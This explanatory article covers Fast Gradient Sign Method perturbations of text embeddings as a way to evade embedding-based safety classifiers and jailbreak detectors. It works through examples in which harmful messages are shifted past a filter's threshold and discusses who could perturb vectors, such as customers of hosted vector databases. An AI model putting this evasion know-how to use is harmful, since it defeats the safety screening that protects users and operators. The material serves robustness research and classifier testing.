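# Fast Gradient Sign Method perturbations of text embeddings and embedding-based safety classifiers

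## What are embedding-based safety classifiers and the Fast Gradient Sign Method?

An embedding-based safety classifier is a small program that screens text for harmful content. A larger model, the encoder, converts the whole text into a single list of numbers called a sentence embedding, and the classifier computes a score from that list. Companies put these classifiers in front of chatbots to catch requests for dangerous help and to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to bypass a language model's safety training.

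The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) causes a model to make mistakes by changing each number in its input by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) devised it for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A sentence embedding is also a list of numbers, so in principle FGSM applies to it too. It is harder to determine whether people who can only submit text could exploit a weakness found by changing the embedding directly, and most of the research on the subject addresses this question.

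### From a message to a decision

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that first runs a quick check for encoded passages in a message and decodes any it finds. A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens. The message "How do I open a locked door?" might become eight tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The encoder, an open model called bge-small-en-v1.5 with about 33 million parameters, looks up a stored vector for each token. This vector is called the token embedding, and at this stage "door" has the same one in every sentence.

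The encoder's layers then mix the vectors with one another, so that the one for "open" comes to depend on "locked" and "door". Out come eight vectors h₁ to h₈ of 384 numbers each. Pooling reduces them to one. Ahmed and colleagues describe a plain average:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

(Some encoders keep the vector at one designated position instead.) The filter then divides e by its length, which puts every text's vector on a sphere of radius 1, so only the vector's direction matters. The result, x, is the sentence embedding.

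Only now does the safety classifier come in. In the simplest case it is logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 384 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z = w·x + b

The raw score z is the logit. The function p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the message if p reaches a threshold. Ahmed and colleagues set theirs at 0.25 by default. If the question about the door had a logit of −2.2, its probability would be about 0.10 and it would pass. Since p rises whenever z does, a threshold of 0.25 on the probability is equivalent to a threshold of about −1.1 on the logit. The decision therefore depends only on which side of a flat boundary the vector lies.

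Other small classifiers can replace logistic regression. A small neural network can learn a curved boundary. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single coordinates (such as whether coordinate 212 is above 0.03), and a random forest averages the outputs of many such trees. With all of these, developers usually freeze the encoder and train only the classifier.

### Why operators use them

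Embedding-based classifiers are attractive because they take less computing time than the main alternative, a guard model, which is a language model with billions of parameters trained to judge other models' inputs and outputs. Ahmed and colleagues list 255 milliseconds per request for one guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 2. Their own filter, which uses logistic regression, averaged about 53 milliseconds from end to end on a modest graphics card. Nearly all of the computing goes into the embedding, which takes 35 milliseconds, and the classifier adds two or three.

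The speed gap depends considerably on hardware, though. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters take only 50 to 90 milliseconds on a faster card. The encoder's smaller size is a more reliable advantage. An encoder with 33 million parameters is more than 200 times smaller than such a guard and can run on the operator's own machines, so private messages need not go to an outside service.

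Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, paired four ready-made encoders with neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, and also tried looking up the nearest known jailbreaks. Their data contained 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. A random forest on one of the encoders performed best, and it became a commercial NVIDIA product, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*. The classifier, whose description NVIDIA updated in July 2025, takes a vector of 768 numbers and returns a label and a confidence score. According to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, the encoder can run on a GPU or a CPU, while the classifier needs only a CPU.

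On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from places such as Reddit and Discord, Galinkin and Sablotny's random forest missed 4.4% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts. PromptGuard, a public detector they ran for comparison, flagged about half of the harmless prompts. On another collection, ToxicChat, the same forest missed 81% of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks, and PromptGuard did better. Galinkin and Sablotny have some doubts about ToxicChat's labels, but such a large difference suggests that one dataset isn't enough to judge a classifier of this kind, even on unperturbed inputs.

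Many studies measure a classifier's quality with a single number, the ROC-AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers but less useful for running one, because a filter can rank texts well and still let harmful ones through if its threshold is in the wrong place. Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, also cite a finding that the usual way of splitting data into training and test sets can inflate the ROC-AUC by up to 8.4 points, compared with testing on a dataset left out of training entirely.

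### Probes on a model's own activations

A small classifier can take even less computation if it uses the vectors that a chatbot's language model already computes for every token in a message, because it then doesn't need a separate encoder. Researchers call these vectors activations and the classifier a probe. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described probes of this kind in January 2026.

The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe computes w·x for each token's activation and averages the results. Averaging the scores gives the same number as scoring the average:

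(w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n = w·[(x₁ + … + xₙ) / n]

So this probe is a linear classifier on a pooled embedding, with the language model as the encoder and no scaling to length 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write their probe as σ(W·ψ + b), where ψ is the activations and σ is the squashing function above. This is the same formula as logistic regression, so any mathematical result that follows from the form of a linear classifier on embeddings also applies to these probes, at least when one perturbs the vector itself.

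Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and that their findings have informed probes now running in Gemini. They also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe as the first stage of a cascade, which sends suspicious conversations to a more expensive check instead of refusing them immediately. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, a probe that shares the language model's computation adds about 4 milliseconds.

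Probes vary in size. One linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, while *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses 12.6 million alongside a language model with 8 billion. Some probes are also nonlinear. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) fits a curved boundary to the activation of the last token. The simple algebra for a flat boundary does not apply to such a detector, although it still has a gradient.

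### The gradient-sign step

FGSM starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and replaces it with

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, a list of n numbers, and x′ is the perturbed input. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is given the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of n slopes that show how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of x increases, with the model's weights held fixed. The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1, each negative slope with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The budget ε sets how far each coordinate moves.

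The Fast Gradient Sign Method uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, not its size, because no coordinate may move by more than ε. If the loss near x is approximated by a linear function, each coordinate changes the loss by its slope times its movement, independently of the others. The best move for each coordinate is therefore the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, whether its slope is steep or shallow. This means one gradient computation is enough to find the best perturbation for the linear approximation. Earlier work had found adversarial inputs with a much slower numerical search.

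Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, because the logit is linear in x. Raising the loss on a harmful message means lowering the logit, so the step becomes x′ = x − ε · sign(w). The direction depends only on the weights w, so every harmful message's embedding shifts by the same vector. No other perturbation within the budget lowers the score further.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method does not work directly on tree-based classifiers such as random forests. A random forest's score stays constant until some coordinate crosses a cut-off and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction in which to change the embedding. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) note in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that researchers have still found tree-based models vulnerable to small changes.

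### Why many tiny changes add up

The early guesses about why small changes fool neural networks blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the reverse: the networks are too linear. In a linear model the signed step changes the logit by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. If there are n weights and their average size is m, the change is

ε · m · n

No coordinate moves by more than ε, however long the list is, but the effect on the output grows in proportion to the list's length, n.

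In a hypothetical classifier, the embedding has 384 coordinates, every weight has size 0.5, and ε is 0.01. The signed step then shifts the logit by 0.01 × 0.5 × 384 = 1.92. A harmful message with a logit of 0.6 has a probability of about 0.65, well above a threshold of 0.25. After the step, its logit is −1.32 and its probability is 0.21, so the filter lets it through. If each coordinate instead moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.1. The signed step has about twenty times the effect because all 384 changes shift the logit in the same direction. This is also why a classifier can withstand random noise but fail against the signed step.

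Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on images. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. At the same ε, a simple linear classifier for all ten digits had an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network had an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

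The linear explanation of why FGSM works is disputed for deep networks. Many deep networks consist of a great number of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on roughly the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lay many pieces apart, and that the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries between pieces than random directions did. FGSM can therefore work on deep networks even if the original explanation is wrong. The dispute has little bearing on a logistic regression on a fixed sentence embedding, because that classifier is linear by construction. It matters when the gradient has to run back through the encoder to the token embeddings.

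### Budgets, repeated steps and access

FGSM measures its perturbation budget with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same perturbation can be much larger by one measure than by the other. In the invented case, the L∞ size is 0.01, but the L2 length is 0.01 × √384, or about 0.2, which is a fifth of the length of the embedding itself.

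Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single large step with many small ones. It recomputes the gradient after each step and, if the point has left the allowed region, moves it to the nearest point inside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat FGSM as a one-step version of PGD and a weaker attack. On a purely linear classifier with the same L∞ budget, the extra steps don't help because FGSM's single step already reaches the worst point.

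Both methods need gradients, so they normally assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's structure and weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Li and colleagues distinguish the case where the attacker sees the model's scores from the harder one where the attacker sees only the final labels. Attacks can still work with black-box access, because perturbations made on one model often fool another model trained for the same task.

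Embedding-based classifiers tend to fall between the two. Their encoders are often publicly available, as bge-small-en-v1.5 is, and NVIDIA names the encoders that its random forest accepts. An outsider can then compute the exact sentence embedding of any text, even if the operator keeps the small classifier's weights secret. A probe on a private model's activations is less exposed. A main argument for probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* is that someone with only chat access cannot observe the vectors that the probe scores.

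## How does a gradient-sign step carry over from pixels to embeddings?

FGSM can't be applied directly to a message, because a message is a string of characters and a small number such as 0.01 can't be added to a letter. The step has to be applied to a list of numbers that the model computes between the message and the score, such as an embedding. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) credits Papernot and colleagues with the first attempt. They worked out how a recurrent network's output depended on the embeddings of its input words and used FGSM to find a perturbation. However, they chose which words to replace at random, which made grammatical errors very likely.

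In an embedding-based filter, the step can perturb either the token embeddings or the finished sentence embedding, and some researchers attach an autoencoder to add a third option. The formula is the same for all three, but the gradient is computed through a different part of the pipeline, and an ε that is negligible for one can be enormous for another.

### What the gradient passes through

At the sentence embedding, the gradient passes through the small classifier and nothing else. For logistic regression and a harmful text, it is

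∇ₓL = (p − 1) · w

where p is the predicted probability of harm. Since p − 1 is negative, every slope has the opposite sign to its weight. The size of the gradient depends on p, and it becomes tiny when the classifier is nearly certain. Its signs don't depend on p at all, so the signed step is as long for a text scored at 0.999 as for one scored at 0.6. If the small classifier is a neural network, the signs can change from text to text, and one step is only an approximation.

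Perturbing the token embeddings requires backpropagating through the classifier, the scaling to length 1, the pooling and every layer of the encoder. The resulting gradient has one slope for each number in each token's embedding, so an eight-token message in an encoder with 384 numbers per token has 3,072 slopes. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a method for training language models on perturbed inputs, changes only these looked-up vectors, not the separate vectors that encode each token's position.

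If the encoder averages its n final token vectors to form the sentence embedding, then, ignoring scaling, the logit's gradient with respect to each token vector is w/n. A signed step would therefore shift every token vector equally, and their average would shift by the same amount, just as if we had moved the sentence embedding directly. In earlier layers, the gradient differs from token to token because the encoder mixes the tokens.

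It is less clear how well a single linear step predicts its effect across many layers, and the evidence comes from image networks. As the previous section described, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. But Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that the gradient's size closely predicted the damage from small perturbations. The two findings may be compatible, because a function can consist of many small linear pieces and still have a fairly steady slope on average.

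An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses a text into a vector, called the code, and a decoder network that writes a text from that vector. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, applied FGSM to such a code with ε = 0.05. The classifier they attacked takes the decoded text as input, so the gradient has to pass back through the classifier and then the decoder. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so the gradient can pass through only if something smooth replaces that choice, such as the decoder's probability for each word.

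Sooksatra and colleagues tested this on news stories in four categories. The step moved 27.7% of sports stories into world news, but only 2.4% of world stories into sports. These figures reflect the decoder as well as the classifier, because the decoder alters a text even when its code is unperturbed. It turned a story about American cyclists winning Olympic medals into one about Indian cricket.

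### The signed step against random signs

For a linear classifier, a short derivation shows exactly what the signed step does. Let δ be a perturbation in which no coordinate exceeds ε. The logit w·x + b then changes by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d

where d is the number of coordinates. No term can fall below −ε|wᵢ|, and each one reaches that minimum when δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). Adding up the minima gives

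w·(x − ε · sign(w)) + b = (w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. It equals m · n from the previous section.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides each coordinate's direction. Each term is now +ε|wᵢ| or −ε|wᵢ| with equal chance, so the average change is zero. The variances of independent terms add up, which makes the typical change

ε · √(w₁² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

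The signed step therefore beats random signs by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If the weights look like draws from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, their average absolute value is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8sd, ‖w‖₂ is about s√d, and the factor is

√(2d/π)

This is about 16 for 384 coordinates and 22 for 768. The factor is largest, at √d, when all the weights have equal size, and it drops towards 1 if a single weight dominates.

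Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove a general version for any model with a gradient. To a first approximation, a perturbation can raise the loss by at most ε times the L1 norm of the gradient under an L∞ budget of ε, and by at most ε times the L2 norm under an L2 budget of ε.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also correct the claim that the effect grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, d. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that the average weight stays fixed as inputs get longer. But developers usually start a network with weights that shrink as 1/√d, which keeps the outputs at a steady scale, so the effect grows as √d instead. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for untrained networks and report that the pattern persisted after training, though strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps gradients small) removed it. A logistic regression on embeddings needn't follow the same rule,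 since its weights depend on how its developer trained and regularised it, so only the comparison with random noise carries over dependably.

### A worked example in four coordinates

Take a classifier with w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = −0.5 that blocks a text when the probability of harm is at least one half, which means a logit of zero or more. Harmful text A has the embedding x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Its squares add up to 1, so it has length 1. Its logit is

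1 − 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.5

This is a probability of 0.62, and the filter blocks the text.

The absolute weights add up to 4, so a signed step with ε = 0.2 lowers the logit by 0.8. The step subtracts 0.2 from the first and third coordinates and adds 0.2 to the other two, which gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, −0.3). The logit falls to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43, so the filter would let this vector through. Random signs would typically move the logit by 0.2 × 2.35, or about 0.47, and would raise it as often as lower it.

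However, the new vector has length 0.87, and many encoders output only vectors of length 1. Dividing every coordinate by 0.87 returns the vector to the unit sphere. The logit becomes −0.27, and text A still passes the classifier.

Text B has the embedding (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and a logit of 1.5. The same step produces (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which is the original multiplied by 0.6, and lowers the logit to 0.7. Rescaling restores the original embedding and logit, so the step has no effect. With ε = 0.4, the logit before rescaling would be −0.1, and a tester who forgot to rescale would record a successful evasion even though the encoder cannot output that vector for any text.

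The difference between the two texts is one of direction. For a vector of length 1,

w·x = ‖w‖₂ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector. Rescaling discards any movement towards or away from the origin and keeps only the rotation. Text A lies about 65° from w and text B about 31°, while the decision boundary lies at about 78°. Text A therefore needs a rotation of at least 13° to get through, and text B needs 46°, however one produces it.

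To find a direction that survives rescaling, one can include the rescaling in the computation of the gradient. For an embedding of length 1, the logit's gradient then becomes

w − (w·x)x

which is w without the part that points along x. For text B this is (1, 0, −0.5, 0.5). A signed step against it leaves the second coordinate alone and gives (0.3, −0.5, 0.7, −0.7), which has a logit of 1.07 after rescaling. The filter still blocks text B, but this time the embedding has really moved. Goodfellow and colleagues had found something similar with images: rotating an input by a small angle in the direction of the gradient also produced adversarial examples reliably.

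Text B is an extreme case, because its coordinates are all the same size and their signs match the signs of the weights. A real embedding with 768 coordinates is very unlikely to fit this pattern. If the signed step is perpendicular to the embedding, a budget of 0.01 lengthens the vector by only about 4%, and rescaling changes little. Rescaling will probably still remove some of the step's effect, because texts that a classifier scores as harmful have embeddings that partly line up with w. Testers can account for this by rescaling before they compute the score, which takes almost no extra computation.

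### What "small" means without pixels

Image researchers can justify their choice of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues note that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should therefore not respond to changes that small. In their best-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel matched the smallest bit of the image encoding. For handwritten digits, they justified a much larger ε of 0.25 on the grounds that each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the result.

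Neither storage precision nor human vision gives a reason for choosing a particular perturbation budget ε for an embedding, because computers store its coordinates far more finely than any budget in use and no person looks at them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat the choice of norm as a model of human perception and ε as the threshold of what people notice, and they say that finding a norm that matches perception would be a separate project. The problem is harder for sentence embeddings because people read the text, not the vector. Zhu and colleagues assume that a model's prediction should stay the same when the perturbation is small. This is reasonable for training, but it doesn't show that a nearby vector still represents a harmful request.

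Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that a small change to a sentence, such as adding "not", can reverse its meaning, whereas a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda.

Pixels also have a fixed range, so an image tool can clip any value that falls outside it. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping as an option in the library's FGSM code. Embedding coordinates generally have no such limits. For sentence embeddings of length 1, the closest equivalent is to rescale the perturbed vector to that length. For token embeddings there may be no equivalent, and training can make a fixed ε negligible by enlarging the embeddings. To prevent this, *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016), which trains text classifiers on perturbed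 word embeddings, first standardises the embeddings by their mean and variance. Zhu and colleagues do not standardise theirs.

The coordinates of an embedding can vary by different amounts. If one coordinate ranges over 0.4 across ordinary texts and another over only 0.02, a step of 0.01 is a fortieth of the first range and half of the second. The signed step moves both coordinates by the same amount, so it may push the narrower one to values that no ordinary text produces. Scaling each coordinate's step to its usual spread would avoid this, but it would change the attack and its perturbation budget.

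A deeper problem with measuring embeddings one coordinate at a time is that the axes of a finished sentence embedding are largely a matter of convention, whereas a pixel is a real place in the picture. Rotating the whole embedding space, and w with it, would leave every logit and every angle between texts unchanged, but it would change the effect of a signed step. In the worked example, w has length 2.35. The signed step lowers the logit by 0.8 in the original axes, by 0.47 if the space is rotated so that w lies along a single axis, and by 0.94 if it is rotated so that w spreads evenly over all four. The classifier, the text and ε are the same in all three cases, so a failure rate at a given L∞ budget depends partly on the coordinates in which the encoder happens to express its output.

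### Converting one budget into another

The straight-line length of a perturbation doesn't depend on the axes, which makes it a better basis for comparison. A signed step moves each of d coordinates by ε, so if no slope is exactly zero its L2 length is

√(ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the rule ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p) to compare attacks under different norms. For p = 2 and d = 768, an ε_∞ of 0.01 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.28. A perturbation of length r < 1 can rotate an embedding of length 1 by at most arcsin(r), which is about 16° here.

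| Signed step, ε per coordinate | L2 length at d = 384 | Largest rotation | L2 length at d = 768 | Largest rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.1° | 0.03 | 1.6° |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 5.6° | 0.14 | 8.0° |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 11.3° | 0.28 | 16.1° |
| 0.02 | 0.39 | 23.1° | 0.55 | 33.7° |

A typical coordinate of such an embedding has a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.036, so a change of 0.01 is more than a quarter of its size. A budget of 0.25, which leaves a handwritten digit readable, would produce a perturbation almost seven times as long as the embedding, so budgets from image research are too large to use here.

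An angle of 16° corresponds to a cosine similarity (the usual measure of closeness between embeddings) of 0.96, and whether that is a large change depends on the encoder. If the encoder typically places two paraphrases of a request more than 16° apart, a classifier that fails within 16° is failing under changes smaller than those ordinary rewording produces. The test covers changes much larger than rewording if paraphrases typically lie much closer together. A tester can measure the typical angle between paraphrases for the encoder in question, which is more informative than ε alone.

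If ε stays fixed while d grows, the perturbation gets longer relative to an embedding of length 1, which is part of why the attack gets stronger. If the L2 length is fixed at r instead, a signed step lowers the logit by r‖w‖₁/√d, which is about 0.8r‖w‖₂ for normally distributed weights, regardless of d. Random signs of the same L2 length typically change the logit by only r‖w‖₂/√d, so a higher dimension weakens random noise but doesn't by itself strengthen the signed step.

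For token embeddings, the number of coordinates grows with the length of the text, so a published budget can make a small change per coordinate look large. Miyato and colleagues plot their results at an L2 budget of 5.0, which covers a whole film review, on average 239 words with 256 numbers each. Spread evenly, that is about 0.02 per coordinate, while their standardised coordinates have a typical size of about 1.

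*Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) trains a detector of Bengali hate speech with signed steps of 0.1 on the token embeddings. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses L2-normalised steps of 0.01. The first figure is the change to each number in the embeddings, while the second is the length of the whole step. For a text of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each, the signed step would have a total length of about 28, some 2,800 times that of the L2-normalised step, although the stated budgets differ only by a factor of ten.

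Zhu and colleagues avoid part of this problem when they measure robustness by first setting the budget at 1% of the combined length of the text's token embeddings, so the budget scales with the input. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 coordinates, a 1% budget would allow an equal step of only 0.00036 in every coordinate.

### Signed and L2-normalised steps

Much of the research on text uses a step that keeps the proportions of the gradient and fixes only its total length:

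x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₓL

This step is the best one for a linear loss under an L2 budget, just as the signed step is the best under an L∞ budget. It is called "Fast Gradient L2" in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) and FGM, for Fast Gradient Method, in the phishing paper. Because Xu and colleagues use FGM for the signed step, the formula identifies the method more reliably than the name.

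In the worked example, the signed step of 0.2 has an L2 length of 0.4. An L2-normalised step of the same length lowers text A's logit by 0.4 × 2.35, or 0.94, compared with 0.8 for the signed step. In general, for normally distributed weights, the signed step achieves about 80% of the effect of an L2-normalised step of the same length. It is less effective because it moves every coordinate by the same amount, regardless of how much that coordinate affects the logit.

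However, the L2-normalised step changes text A's first coordinate by 0.34, which exceeds the L∞ budget of 0.2. If the step is scaled down so that its largest change is 0.2, it lowers the logit by only 0.55. Neither kind of step is stronger in general, and a comparison means little unless it states which norm is equal for both steps.

For a linear classifier on a sentence embedding, the choice between a sign step and an L2-normalised step makes a modest difference to the size of the effect. The L2-normalised step has the advantage that rotating the axes doesn't affect it.

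The choice between a signed step and an L2-normalised one matters more for token embeddings. A signed step moves every token by nearly the same distance, whether the token is a full stop or the one word on which the decision depends. With 768 numbers per token and ε at 0.01, each token moves by about 0.28. An L2-normalised step over the whole text can instead move mainly the few tokens with large gradients. Li and Qiu (2021), in *TAVAT*, still find a single budget for the whole text too crude, since some tokens carry much more of the meaning than others. Their method also limits each token's perturbation separately, with a looser limit for tokens with larger gradients. It starts each token's perturbation from what it has learned about that token in other texts. This makes sense for words but wouldn't for pixels, because a word carries similar information wherever it occurs, while a pixel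 at a given position may show anything.

The phishing paper prefers the L2-normalised step on the grounds that it gives smoother perturbations. People who use this step mostly want to train better classifiers, not produce attacks, and they have no pixel range to respect, so they have little reason to limit each coordinate separately. Zhu and colleagues' version takes several such steps for each batch of training texts, and *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) still tried that version on a reasoning task. The signed step is still used mainly because it is simple. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* chose it for speed, but the time saved comes from taking one step instead of many, and a single L2-normalised step would be just as quick.

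Xu and colleagues compared a signed step with one proportional to the gradient, both on word embeddings. They replaced each perturbed vector with the nearest real word and tuned the two attacks to do similar damage to classifiers of restaurant and film reviews. They then measured how much of the original wording survived with BLEU, a word-overlap score with a maximum of 100. Under mild attacks, the proportional step preserved more on a convolutional network (89 against 66), while the signed step was slightly ahead on a recurrent network (35 against 29). When they strengthened the attacks until the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 97% to between 70% and 80%, both scores were below 5 and the reviews were incoherent.

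## Can a perturbed embedding be turned back into text?

Most chatbot users can only type messages. To exploit a weakness at a perturbed vector x′, they would need a text that the encoder maps to x′ or close to it, and that still asks for what they want. A few other people can change vectors more directly.

### Who can change an embedding

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted vector databases, which find documents by comparing embeddings. Customers compute the embeddings and send only those, so the service never receives the text. If such a service screened content with an embedding-based classifier, a customer could add a signed step to each vector before sending it.

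A customer who didn't need the vector for anything else could skip the gradient and send the embedding of a harmless sentence. FGSM becomes useful when the vector must also serve another purpose, for example retrieving the right documents from a database. The operator can prevent both by computing the embeddings itself, but then customers have to hand over their text.

An intruder could do the same inside an operator's system. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, list places where vectors exist apart from their texts, including databases, caches and the traffic between parts of a system. They are concerned with people who read these vectors, but someone who could also write to them between the encoder and the classifier could perturb them.

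People who run an open-weight model on their own machine control every vector in it, including the token embeddings. They have little reason to fool a safety classifier there, since they can delete it. But they can compute gradients for as long as they like to look for texts that might also get past the classifier of another operator who uses the same encoder.

Embeddings can also shift without an attacker. If an operator updates the encoder but keeps the old classifier, every text gets a somewhat different embedding, which the classifier's weights may no longer fit. Nothing aligns this shift with the gradient, so it will usually change a score less than a signed step of the same length. But it affects every text at once, and ordinary messages produce the shifted embeddings, so nobody has to search for text that matches them.

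### The embedding gap

An encoder turns any sentence into a vector, but many vectors are not the embedding of any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. They also use the term more loosely for other mismatches between vectors and meaning, such as when an encoder places two unrelated sentences close together.

Short texts are far too few to fill the embedding space. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ different texts of 32 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Dividing each of 384 coordinates into only ten steps gives 10³⁸⁴ cells, so almost all the cells would be empty even if every text had its own. Texts of 500 tokens would outnumber the cells, however, so counting alone can't rule out that some long, meaningless string lands near any given vector.

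Casadio and colleagues measured how the embeddings of real sentences are spread, using one dataset of questions asking a chatbot whether it is human and another of medical queries. Each embedding had 30 numbers. Around the embedding of each training sentence, they drew a cube that extended ε either way along each dimension. They then generated variants of the sentences with typos, dropped words, changed tenses and similar edits, and counted how many variants had embeddings inside any of the cubes.

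With ε at 0.005, the cubes held 1.95% of the variants of the chatbot questions and 0.09% (10 of 11,209) of the variants of the medical queries. With ε at 0.05, they held 38% and 28%. Even these larger cubes filled less than one part in 10²¹ of the box that encloses the training sentences. Variants of a sentence therefore cluster in a tiny part of the space, and a point chosen without regard to them is very unlikely to be near one. The percentages are only a rough estimate of how many rewordings the cubes hold, because some of the edits, such as adding a negation, change what a sentence means.

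### Snapping to the nearest word

The oldest way to recover text is to replace each perturbed token embedding with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary. This can fail in two ways, and a small two-dimensional example shows both.

Suppose a model stores three words as points in a plane: "door" at (0.5, 0.4), "gate" at (0.8, 0.5) and "Tuesday" at (0.3, 0.7). The message is "How do I open a locked door?", and the gradient of the loss at "door" is (−0.2, 1). A signed step with ε = 0.1 moves the point to (0.4, 0.5). The new point is 0.14 from "door", 0.22 from "Tuesday" and 0.40 from "gate". Replacing it with the nearest word gives "door" again, so the attack fails because the message is unchanged.

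With ε = 0.2, the point reaches (0.3, 0.6), which is 0.28 from "door" and only 0.10 from "Tuesday", so the message becomes "How do I open a locked Tuesday?" The classifier may well let this through, but it is no longer a meaningful request. "Gate", the one sensible replacement, is not selected because the step moves away from it.

In general, a perturbation δ takes a word v closer to another word u than to v itself when

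δ · (u − v) > ‖u − v‖² / 2

This means the part of the step towards u must cover more than half the distance. For "Tuesday", the right-hand side is 0.065, and the left-hand side is 0.05 for the smaller step and 0.10 for the larger one. With hundreds of coordinates, even a long step may not point towards any particular word. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that the perturbed vectors in standard adversarial training typically no longer correspond to any word in the dictionary.

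Early attempts produced poor text. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) reports that FGSM changed a classifier's prediction but left the text unreadable. According to *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), the nearest-neighbour method produces word salad because it treats every token as equally vulnerable and replaces them all. Xu and colleagues obtained their incoherent reviews with this method. They also describe a variant that swaps words one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable.

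Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover*, changed far fewer words. Grover is a language model that can write and detect fake news, and this student project tested the detector. Ji and colleagues call their method FGSM, but they added a multiple of the gradient to the token embeddings, not its sign. They then looked for the most similar token in the vocabulary and accepted it if its cosine similarity to the perturbed vector exceeded 0.18. This threshold is very loose, allowing an angle of almost 80°. They chose it because it changed only one or two words per article.

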